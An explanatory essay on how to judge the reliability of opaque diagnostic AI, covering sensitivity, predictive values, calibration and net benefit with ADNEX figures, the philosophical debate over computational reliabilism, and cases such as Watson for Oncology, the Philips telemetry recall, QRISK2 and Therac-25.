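# Reliability indicators for medical AI: what counts as evidence that a diagnostic system can be trusted

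## What it means for a diagnostic AI system to be reliable

A diagnostic AI system is software that takes patient data, such as a scan, a heart tracing or blood results, and returns a judgement about disease. The judgement may be a label, a probability or an alert. Developers build most recent systems with machine learning rather than by writing diagnostic rules by hand. They collect past cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the software until its outputs closely match those answers.

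A doctor who sees "malignant, 34%" on a screen usually cannot retrace how the software arrived at the figure, and often its developers cannot either. Philosophers of science call this opacity. In *Grounds for trust*, a paper on computer simulations, Durán and Formanek (2018) call a process opaque to a person who can neither access nor survey all the steps that would justify its result.

Trust in an opaque system has to rest on evidence other than its calculations, such as tests on patients whose diagnosis doctors already know, or the system's record in other hospitals. A reliability indicator is any method, measure, practice or competence that gives reason to think a system is usually right in its intended use. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that such indicators can justify belief in an output even when nobody can follow how the system produced it, a position called computational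 reliabilism. Whether they can do so in medicine depends a good deal on what exactly "usually right" means.

### From labelled cases to a decision

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It is closer to classical statistics than to the large neural networks that read scans, but both are scored the same way. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use it as their worked example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and publish all the counts.

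Every training case needs a label, here "malignant" or "benign", which comes from a reference standard. *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (EQUATOR Network, 2015) defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for an error-free method. Such a method is seldom available in medicine. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many labels are one specialist's reading, and that specialists in radiology and pathology often disagree with each other. A test score measures agreement with the reference standard, so a system can score well by reproducing the standard's mistakes.

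The trained model returns a number, and a threshold turns that number into an action. With ADNEX, a common recommendation is 10%: at or above that probability the surgeon performs advanced surgery, and below it a more conservative operation. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a surgeon who uses this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer, because missing a cancer is so much worse than operating unnecessarily. Clinicians from different countries gave a range of reasonable thresholds, from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers), and no statistic can settle which one is right. Cabitza and colleagues complain that developers often leave the threshold at 50%, which rarely matches any trade-off that a doctor would make.

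Before anyone uses the model, developers test it on cases they held back from training. A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training cases, and its score on those cases would then overstate its accuracy. Held-back cases avoid this problem, but they usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training cases. Cabitza and colleagues treat results on them as an upper bound on performance elsewhere. An external test is stricter because it uses patients from places or times that played no part in development. The external test of ADNEX covered 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

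### The measures

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women. Of these, 414 had cancer (true positives, TP) and 164 did not (false positives, FP). Of the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had benign tumours (true negatives, TN) and 20 had cancer (false negatives, FN). The usual accuracy measures are ratios calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Plain meaning | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
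|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill people correctly flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people correctly cleared | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are ill | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 72% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of cleared people who are healthy | TN / (TN + FN) | 296 / 316 = 94% |
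| Overall accuracy | Share of all people correctly classified | (TP + TN) / everyone | 710 / 894 = 79% |

Sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the condition, and specificity among healthy patients, which here means only that they don't have the condition in question. The doctor does not yet know which group a patient belongs to. The predictive values are calculated among patients who received the same output, which is all the doctor has. A doctor looking at a flag therefore wants the positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged patient has the condition, although people tend to quote sensitivity and specificity.

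The AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one:

AUC = P(score of ill person > score of healthy person)

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible threshold. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. This means that if each of the 434 women with cancer is paired with each of the 460 women without it, the model gives the woman with cancer the higher risk in about 91% of the 199,640 pairs. The AUC is not the share of women classified correctly, which was 79% at the 10% threshold.

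Because the AUC depends only on order, it cannot detect probabilities that are wrong across the board. Van Calster and colleagues give a stark illustration: divide every ADNEX probability by 100 and the AUC stays exactly the same, though the model would now advise against advanced surgery even for women at extreme risk. Calibration is the property that such a change destroys. A model is calibrated if, among people given a probability *p*, the share who turn out to be ill is also *p*:

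P(ill | predicted probability = *p*) = *p*

The crudest check compares the total number of cancers predicted with the number found. The ADNEX probabilities for the 894 women added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, so the model underestimated risk in this group. Van Calster and colleagues then rescaled the probabilities to fit the observed outcomes. This did not change the ranking of the women, and so did not change the AUC, but it put more women above the 10% threshold. Sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%. A hospital that adopts a 10% threshold because the AUC is good may therefore be applying quite a different risk threshold from the one it intended.

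### Why "90% accurate" is not yet information

If a diagnostic system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, the probability that a positive result is correct depends on the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 2,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 10 |
| People who are healthy | 8,000 | 9,900 |
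| False alarms | 800 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 1,800 / 2,600 = 69% | 90 / 1,080 = 8% |

In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The same software has an overall accuracy of 90% in both a specialist clinic and a general population. In the clinic, where one patient in five is ill, most of its alarms are right, but in the general population eleven in twelve are wrong. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide when a disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, a program that labelled everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but would miss everyone who was ill.

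Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. At 1% prevalence the imagined system meets that standard, with 9,000 true outputs in 10,000, yet a doctor who believed its alarms would nearly always be mistaken. The doctor could safely believe its all-clears, since 8,910 of the 8,920 are correct. So it seems that reliability has to be judged separately for each kind of output and each group of patients, rather than for the system as a whole.

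Whether a predictive value of 8% is acceptable depends on the next step. An alarm that raises the probability of disease from 1% to 8% may be well worth having if the next step is a cheap and harmless second test, but it is unacceptable if the next step is surgery. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the patients, the threshold and the purpose. Under the STARD guideline, researchers should report all three, including who was eligible and in what setting, which cut-offs they used and whether they fixed them in advance, and the test's intended use, such as screening or diagnosis. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 18 new or modified items, among them descriptions of the datasets and of possible bias.

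The example also makes a simplifying assumption, that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% wherever the system goes. In practice they move too. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, equipment or practice on which developers built a system and those it meets in use. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, retell a simple case. A system learns to recognise COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell; the virus mutates; a few years later those symptoms are less typical of the disease and performance drops. Doctors could see the problem coming if they knew that the system relied on those symptoms, but with an opaque system they may not know. Shifts of place can matter as much as shifts of time. Durán suggests that some algorithms are reliable only locally, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer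 treatments. In South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians. (Agreement with local clinicians is a rather weak reference standard, so the mismatch does not by itself establish who was wrong.)

### Five kinds of evidence

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability for computer simulations: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Counting verification and validation separately gives five kinds of evidence, worded here to fit diagnosis.

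- Verification: does the software correctly compute what its designers specified, for example when someone runs it on problems with known solutions?
- Validation: do the outputs agree with observed facts about patients?
- Robustness analysis: does a result survive changes in the data, the setting or the model?
- Track record: how often has this system, or the method behind it, succeeded and failed in use?
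- Clinician expertise: can a doctor who knows the disease and the patient tell when an output is plausible and when it is not?

Two of these sources, robustness analysis and expert knowledge, change somewhat when applied to clinical AI instead of simulations. Durán and Formanek use robustness analysis to mean building several models with different structures and looking for a result that they share. In medical AI it more often means varying the data given to one model, which is how Cabitza and colleagues use the term. The experts in *Grounds for trust* are largely the people who supply a simulation's theory and assumptions, whereas a clinician typically receives a finished product. Even for simulations, Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge on its own a rather weak source because it can be idiosyncratic, and they rank verification and validation above it.

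### Three claims that evidence may support

People who call a diagnostic system "proven" may mean that the software works as specified, that its outputs are correct, or that patients are better off when clinicians use it. One of these can easily be true without the others. For example, a calculator can run a risk formula without bugs even though the formula is wrong for the patients being assessed. Similarly, a correct output doesn't help a patient whose doctor would have made the same decision without it.

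Regulators make similar, though not identical, distinctions. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national authorities align their rules, divides the clinical evaluation of medical software into three parts: valid clinical association, meaning a real link between the kind of output and the condition; analytical validation; and clinical validation (IMDRF, 2017). The April 2026 draft of IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists verification and validation as one step, followed by further steps for deployment, monitoring and the evaluation of real-world performance.

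Verification bears on whether the software works as specified, and validation on whether its outputs are correct. The move from correct outputs to better-off patients is the one that people most often make without evidence. Van Calster and colleagues object to it directly: good discrimination (a high AUC) and good calibration do not entitle anyone to conclude that a model should guide decisions. They recommend a further measure, net benefit, which puts the harm of a false alarm on the same scale as the benefit of a true one. For a threshold *t* and *N* patients:

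Net benefit = TP / *N* − (FP / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At the 10% threshold, each false positive has a weight of one ninth. ADNEX then has a net benefit of 0.443, slightly above the 0.428 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery. Compared with operating on everyone, using ADNEX spares 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but misses 20 cancers. The weight treats one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so sparing 296 women offsets about 33 missed cancers, which is more than the 20 missed. A surgeon who thought a missed cancer was twenty times as bad as an unnecessary operation would favor operating on everyone, because sparing 296 women would then offset only about 15 missed cancers.

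Net benefit calculations assume that doctors act on every output and that treatment works as expected. In practice, doctors may overrule the system, or follow it when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, notes that a prediction does not necessarily improve care unless it changes a decision, reduces uncertainty, saves time, prevents an error or helps the patient understand. The most direct way to test whether a system improves care is to compare patients whose clinicians had it with similar patients whose clinicians did not. Cabitza and colleagues write that very few of the thousands of medical models researchers have developed over the past decade have reached routine care with a measurable effect on outcomes, costs or satisfaction.

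## The proposal to trust opaque systems on outside evidence

Computational reliabilism grew out of an older theory of justified belief. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not understand the process. People who recognise a friend across the street are justified in believing the friend is there, though few could explain how the brain identifies a face. Durán and Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended it to medical AI.

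### Reliable or merely lucky

Durán and Formanek borrow an example from Goldman about an espresso machine that makes a good cup today. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. If it is unreliable and today's cup was a fluke, a good cup tomorrow is less likely. With computer results in place of coffee, the condition is:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that got lucky the first time)

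Durán and Jongsma apply this to an imaginary black box called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. In their view, dose-AI's reliability justifies medical staff in believing that a dose is right, even though none of them can follow its calculations.

The condition compares a reliable process with a lucky one but sets no threshold. A dose-AI that was right 60% of the time would satisfy it when compared with a system right 50% of the time. Durán and Jongsma also say that a reliable algorithm gives trustworthy results "most of the time", but taken literally this means only a little more than half, which is far too low for chemotherapy. Even 99% might be too low, depending on whether a wrong dose is 2% too high or ten times too high. So a hospital has to set its own standard of accuracy for each use.

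The condition also doesn't help anyone find out whether dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt the four indicators from the work on simulations for this purpose, but say that some need adjusting for medical AI and that others should be added.

Robustness analysis shows why adjustment is necessary. Durán and Formanek describe how Ajelli and colleagues compared two models of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One model simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other tracked whole populations and the travel between them. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5–10% more of the population infected. Since their structures differed so much, the agreement on timing was probably not a by-product of either model's simplifications. Comparable evidence is harder to obtain in diagnosis. Two neural networks trained on the same labelled scans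 may agree only because they learned the same labelling mistakes.

Durán and Formanek ranked expert knowledge low, but it is the indicator that interests Durán and Jongsma most, because medicine depends so heavily on expert judgement. They expect doctors to remain at the centre of medical decisions, with technology supporting them. However, the doctors who vouch for a system may not be independent, since they are often the people whose judgement it is supposed to improve.

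### The regress argument against transparency

One alternative to outside evidence is to make the algorithm transparent. Developers can build an interpretable predictor, a second algorithm that shows which features led the first to its output. For a skin cancer classifier, the interpretable predictor might relate a mole's size, shape and colour to the label "melanoma". The doctor would see something like a decision tree, or a heatmap colouring the parts of the image that influenced the result.

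Durán and Jongsma argue that this does not solve the problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor cannot survey algorithm A, so developers supply a tool P to explain it.
2. The doctor looks at P's heatmap and comes to believe that it shows how A works.
3. That belief is justified only if there is reason to think that P represents A correctly. P might ignore variables that matter, or group cases in a misleading way.
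4. P is also an algorithm that the doctor cannot survey. Making P transparent would take another tool, and the same question would arise about that one.

This is a persuasive warning against taking heatmaps at face value. But it does not apply to models simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules, because these need no second algorithm. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for excluding black boxes from medicine altogether in favour of interpretable models. Durán and Jongsma respond by asking whether building only interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI. That depends on how much accuracy doctors would lose by using simpler models, which researchers would have to measure for each task.

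Another problem is that step 4 assumes a doctor can be justified in trusting P only by surveying it, an assumption that Durán and Jongsma reject for A. If outside tests can justify trust in a diagnostic algorithm that nobody can follow, they can do the same for an explanation tool. For example, researchers could plant a known cue in training images and check whether the heatmap highlights it. A computational reliabilist should therefore accept explanation tools that pass such tests. Explanation tools have exposed faulty cues in some chest X-ray classifiers.

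In *Transparent AI*, one of several commentaries on the paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Mishra (2021) agrees with the reliabilist approach but thinks Durán and Jongsma underrate transparency because they conflate different types of opacity. In machine learning, opacity traditionally means a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. A tool that restated the main factors in human terms could reduce that mismatch even if nobody could check every step.

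Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say in their abstract that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out the apparent contradiction. If transparency were necessary, outside evidence could never be enough. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, describe their theory as a "genuine alternative to transparency" that does not require opening the algorithm. They do not withdraw the word "necessary", but their reply makes sense only if transparency is not necessary, which would make it one useful indicator among several.

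Computational reliabilism also faces a regress. A validation study can show that an algorithm is reliable only if the study's methods are reliable. Goldman's theory does not require a justification of the process behind a belief, but Durán and Formanek hold that researchers who rely on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends. In medicine it often ends with the reference standard, such as a biopsy or a specialist's reading, which doctors accept even though they know it is fallible. The case for outside evidence therefore has to be that people can check a biopsy or a patient's later health more easily than the inside of a neural network, not that outside evidence avoids a regress.

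### What should count as an indicator

Because Durán and Formanek had simulations in mind, another commentator in the journal asked for indicators designed for black boxes. The commentator proposed that developers disclose the values and goals behind a system, how they turned these into design requirements, how well the system performs, where it fails, and how retraining changes its outputs. Outsiders could check most of this without following the system's calculations, so this form of transparency is compatible with computational reliabilism.

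Grote's commentary, *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, concerns uncertainty estimates. For example, if a system reports high uncertainty for a scan from a type of machine absent from its training data, a doctor knows to look more carefully. Durán and Jongsma accept such estimates as a further indicator but agree with Grote that they are not enough on their own. One reason is that a system can report low uncertainty when it is wrong. The estimates also need validation, for the same reason predicted probabilities need a calibration check.

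In their reply, Durán and Jongsma stress that they never meant their list to be complete or to rank the indicators. Different indicators have different merits and support different degrees of trust. This makes the theory flexible, but it also means two hospitals could agree on all the evidence about a system and still disagree about whether it was enough.

By 2025 Durán had reorganised the list into three types.

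- Technical performance covers how developers specify, code, test and maintain an algorithm. Verification, validation and robustness analysis belong here, as does the history of the methods that the developers used.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers the knowledge built into the algorithm, such as medical concepts, causal models and the expertise of the people who developed it.
- Social construction of reliability covers what happens when other people examine the outputs, through debate, replication and further experiments.

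Durán added the second and third types because a system can do well technically without deserving belief. His main example is a neural network by Wu and Zhang that classified about 1,850 identity photographs as "criminal" or "non-criminal" from facial features alone. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán takes to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, though AUC does not measure that. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, roughly what guessing would achieve, which was reasonable evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. But it would be absurd to believe that someone is a criminal because of the curve of their mouth. Criminality is a legal and social category, and nothing in the network connected faces with any serious theory of crime.

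A medical example shows why Durán thinks technical performance and scientific grounding are insufficient, even together. Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in care, whereas doctors expect such a prediction to assume the same care for everybody. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores could deprive them of the treatment that had kept them safe. An ordinary validation study would not have revealed this problem, because the predictions matched the outcomes. Someone had to examine how the system handled asthma to notice that the result was medically odd.

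The requirement for scientific grounding is harder to apply to software that reads scans, because many such systems learn from labelled images and contain no explicit theory of disease. Durán calls algorithms with no connection to wider scientific knowledge "just a bunch of data analysis". He allows that it may still be reasonable to believe their outputs if the relevant community later tests them against what it already knows, for instance in clinical trials. So trust in most image classifiers depends almost entirely on validation and on what other researchers find afterwards.

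Durán also says explicitly that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record. A reliable system would usually give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have come up yet. A program that has classified twenty easy scans correctly has a perfect record, but it may have no strong tendency to be right about difficult ones. A new system may also be reliable before it has any record, which helps explain why a sound design counts as evidence. However, nobody can observe a propensity directly, so in practice people have to infer it from tests on a limited number of patients.

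### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma never claim that a doctor should do whatever a reliable algorithm recommends. In their original paper, they imagine an algorithm that detects an increased risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once because the infection is so dangerous. Others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups believe the prediction and think they are putting safety first. They disagree about how to weigh unnecessary treatment against delayed treatment, and the algorithm's reliability does not settle that.

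Véliz and colleagues accept the distinction between belief and action but doubt that it is always clear. An algorithm that appears only to report a diagnosis may already contain a judgement about what counts as a "healthy" or "normal" body. One that recommends chemotherapy may contain assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and with a black box neither doctor nor patient can inspect them. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems present a ranking of suitable treatments instead of a single answer, so that patients can choose according to their own values. That would help with explicit recommendations, but less with a diagnostic label, where the trade-off may lie in a threshold that the patient never sees.

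Responsibility raises a similar difficulty. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how a scanner works. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists and engineers can explain an MRI scanner, while there may be nobody who can explain a large neural network. In their reply to commentaries, Durán and Jongsma agree with Lang that doctors should not have to be programmers too. As a minimum, they want doctors to understand the input data and its quality, and to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure. They also want doctors to watch for a decline in their own skills.

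Véliz and colleagues think people may misjudge how much to trust a system because of automation complacency, a psychological tendency to overestimate the reliability of decision support systems. Even if a black box deserves trust, doctors may not trust it to the right degree. Whether opacity makes complacency better or worse is an open empirical question. Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might offer some protection, because a doctor who could retrace a recommendation would be easier to hold accountable for following it.

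Véliz and colleagues also object that evidence can go out of date. Suppose an algorithm correctly learns that patients from a postcode near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers, and uses this whenever a scan is ambiguous. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the algorithm still diagnoses severe disease there, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. This is hard to notice because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out whether it would ever have caused harm, so a patient who never needed the operation looks the same as one it cured. They conclude that only randomised controlled trials, and not the markers of computational reliability, could reveal such overtreatment.

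They seem right that the four original indicators would probably miss it. But Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, lists clinical trials as an example of a social indicator, so the later theory can accommodate the objection. However, this makes computational reliabilism less distinctive. If every good form of evidence counts as an indicator, the theory comes close to the advice that doctors should trust a system when they have good evidence for it.

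The demand for trials reflects a comparison between algorithms and drugs. Doctors have never needed to know how a drug works before using it, and they used aspirin for many years before anyone understood its mechanism. They rely instead on rigorous testing. Developers of a modern drug study it in the laboratory, give it to small numbers of people to look for harms and find a dose, and then compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger randomised trials. Monitoring continues after approval. Developers of a diagnostic system could proceed similarly, testing it first on stored scans and then on new patients at other hospitals. They could then run it without showing doctors its outputs before starting a randomised trial.

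Véliz and colleagues point out two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Aspirin's mechanism is also a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it. The first difference matters more for testing, since the results of a trial of one version may be weak evidence about the next. Even an algorithm that is never updated can become unreliable because its patient population changes, as the factory example shows. Staged testing would therefore need a way to decide when earlier results no longer apply.

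### Rare but serious errors

Durán reports an objection by the philosopher Paul Humphreys to the idea that reliability means being right most of the time. Humphreys argues that a single egregious error can be reason enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even though it barely changes the error rate. He calls such errors statistically insignificant but serious. His argument is about algorithms in general, but a medical example might be a skin cancer program that is right about thousands of moles and then classifies an obvious advanced melanoma as harmless.

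Durán's reply depends on why the error occurred. A random fault will probably not recur when users run the algorithm again under similar conditions, so they can attribute it to bad luck. This point is unlikely to help much with medical classifiers, because most return the same output each time they receive the same scan. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing surgical masks in front of face recognition cameras, users should suspend trust until the old conditions return or developers adapt the system. If people relied on the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did, they should replace it once a better one is available.

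The hardest errors come from something nobody thought to check. NarxCare, a program that American doctors use to assess the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. For such errors, Durán relies on the social type of indicator, meaning that doctors and researchers should debate and cross-check outputs. He would limit this to critical cases, because checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

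All of these replies assume that somebody notices the error. The woman flagged by NarxCare could object, but a patient who receives a false all-clear usually has no reason to. The replies also work largely by limiting or revising the claim that an algorithm is reliable, which is sensible scientific practice but comes too late for the patient whose case revealed the problem. Durán concedes that his conditions probably do not cover every case. He also suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory could offer, and doctors do make rare, serious mistakes without anyone concluding that medical diagnosis is worthless. Still, an absurd mistake can reveal something that a count of errors does not. If a radiologist mistook a metal clip for a tumour, her colleagues would want to know what she had been looking at in her other scans.

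Testing for such errors in advance is also difficult, for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a system makes serious errors at a rate *p* and a test includes *n* independent cases. The probability of seeing no serious errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

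| Cases with no serious error | Error rate still possible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% |

A system that makes no errors on 3,000 test patients could still have an error rate of up to about 0.1%. In a screening programme that reads 100,000 scans a year, that would mean up to 100 serious errors. The uncertainty is greater for missed disease, because the system can only miss disease in patients who have it. If 1% of the 3,000 patients have cancer, the test includes only 30 cancers, and a system that finds all 30 could still miss about one in ten in wider use.

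The same arithmetic shows why Humphreys thinks counting is not enough. One serious error among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound only from about 0.10% to 0.16%. Anyone who looked only at the numbers would hardly change their mind about the system, whatever the error was.

### Reliable over which cases?

The rule of three assumes that the tested patients resemble the future ones. But a patient belongs to many groups at once, and a system can have a different error rate in each. Stefan Buijsman discusses this problem in *Over what range should reliabilists measure reliability?* (2024). Durán quotes him as saying that we can't determine how reliable a process is without a method for deciding the range of cases over which to measure it.

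Suppose a program classifies skin lesions correctly in 95% of 1,000 test patients. It is right for 97% of the 900 patients with light skin and 77% of the 100 with dark skin. The 95% figure is misleading for a patient with dark skin. The 77% figure may be misleading too if the patient is also young and took the photograph with a phone. Very few test patients may match this one in all these respects. If there were only ten and the program was right about all of them, its error rate for such people could still be as high as 26%. Restricting the estimate to more similar patients therefore makes it more relevant but less precise.

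Medicine has a partial solution in the idea of intended use. If the developer states in advance which patients, equipment and purpose a system is for, nobody can choose the range afterwards to make the results look better. A system can still perform well across its intended use as a whole but badly for a group within it. Deciding which groups to examine separately takes medical judgement, based on what doctors know about how the disease and the images vary.

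Durán mentions Buijsman's problem but sets it aside as a question of method, because he is interested in when belief is justified. The two questions probably cannot be separated so easily. His definition of reliability refers to an "appropriate range of cases", and his advice to suspend trust when conditions change only helps someone who knows which changes matter, which is hard to know with an opaque system.

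### Watson for Oncology

Defenders of computational reliabilism use IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example of a system whose reliability varies from place to place. Its recommendations often differed from those of doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system, so its recommendations reflected the practice of one specialist hospital. Durán and Jongsma write that Watson's reliability differed between that hospital and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Durán suggests that local habits of specifying and using an algorithm explain why Watson, which he describes as successful in the United States, had difficulties abroad.

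The Watson example is weaker than it looks, because it measures agreement with doctors, who may themselves be wrong. If a hospital's cancer specialists choose the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100, a perfect system would agree with them about only those 80, while a system that copied them would agree about all 100 and be wrong about 20. Low agreement in Copenhagen could therefore mean that Watson was worse than the Danish doctors, or better. It's also possible that neither was wrong, since hospitals differ in the drugs they can obtain and the guidelines they follow, and two treatments may be equally good for some patients.

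High agreement at Memorial Sloan Kettering would be no more conclusive, because a system trained by a hospital's own specialists ought to agree with them, even where they are mistaken. Commercial success in the United States is even weaker evidence, since hospitals may buy a product for many reasons. Durán notes reports that many of IBM's claims for the system were exaggerated. An article he cites, by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz in the health news outlet STAT (2018), reported that, according to internal documents, Watson had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments. If that is right, differences in local practice do not explain all of the trouble. Researchers would have had to compare outcomes for patients who received the treatments Watson recommended with outcomes for similar patients who received the local doctors' choice. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether Watson's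 advice was poor or merely reflected another country's practice.

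## Software faults in cardiac monitoring and risk calculators: what verification can catch

Between July 2022 and July 2024, some of the heart events that Philips monitors recorded in American patients at home never reached the technicians who should have reviewed them. The patients wore a device that sends electrocardiogram (ECG) data to a central program, the Monitoring Service Application. The program analyses the data and passes events to a cardiology technician, who can report them to the patient's doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, put the recall in its most serious class. In its public notice, *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, the FDA lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. (Such reports do not establish that a prompt review would have prevented the harm.)

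Some of the events met the criteria for alerting a doctor, including episodes that an algorithm had identified as atrial fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia or heart block. The FDA's recall database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), attributes the fault to a software configuration that disabled a step called Secondary Analysis. It gives the cause as "use error", which the agency may still revise. The FDA does not suggest that the algorithm misread the ECGs, and it does not call the algorithm AI. Philips (2025) also describes a configuration issue that required no software update, so the code itself may have been correct.

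Philips found the problem through surveillance of products already in use and wrote to doctors on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, gives 20 November as the start of the recall. The recall covers 41,282 customers, all of whom relied on a single copy of the software, so one wrong setting could affect patients across the country.

A validation study of the detection algorithm would probably have missed this routing fault, because the algorithm's accuracy on stored ECGs would have been the same with or without it. If a detector catches 95% of dangerous rhythms but 10% of its alerts never reach a technician, the service as a whole catches only about 86%. A more useful test would have been to send recorded ECGs with known arrhythmias through the live service and check that each one appeared in a technician's queue. Philips could also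 have compared the daily number of events needing review with the number that technicians saw.

### The QRISK2 calculator

QRISK2 is a statistical formula that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. British general practitioners (GPs) use it in decisions such as whether to offer statins. In April 2016 the software company TPP found that the version in SystmOne, its patient records system, had been miscalculating some patients' scores. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* puts the number of patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

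GP systems store diagnoses and other facts as codes, and a mapping links these codes to the calculator's inputs. Some of these mappings were wrong, but the formula was not at fault. As Geddes explained in *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, a letter from NHS England, scores were affected when the calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record. Scores were correct when a doctor cleared the fields and typed in the same information, and the online calculator was unaffected.

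The errors may have dated back to 2009, so they could have gone unnoticed for about seven years. TPP could have exposed them by taking a few hundred varied patient records, calculating each score from the pre-filled fields and again from manually entered data, and investigating every difference. Individual GPs had little chance of spotting the problem, since a risk of 8% looks as plausible as one of 12%.

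The average error was fairly small, and the MHRA (2016), the British regulator of medicines and devices, judged the overall risk to patients to be low. The main danger was that an error could move someone across a treatment threshold. By 2016 the recommended threshold for considering statins was a 10% risk, so a patient scored at 8% instead of 12% might have missed treatment. Others may have taken statins unnecessarily, and those cases were hard to correct. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a doctor could not tell from a new score below 10% whether the patient had originally needed the drug.

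This case is also relevant to the argument about transparency, because anyone with the formula could have followed every step of a QRISK2 calculation and still got the wrong answer from the wrong inputs.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine rather than a diagnostic system, but its faults show why testing alone may not be enough. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited began selling it in late 1982 and installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the software faults behind three of the overdoses.

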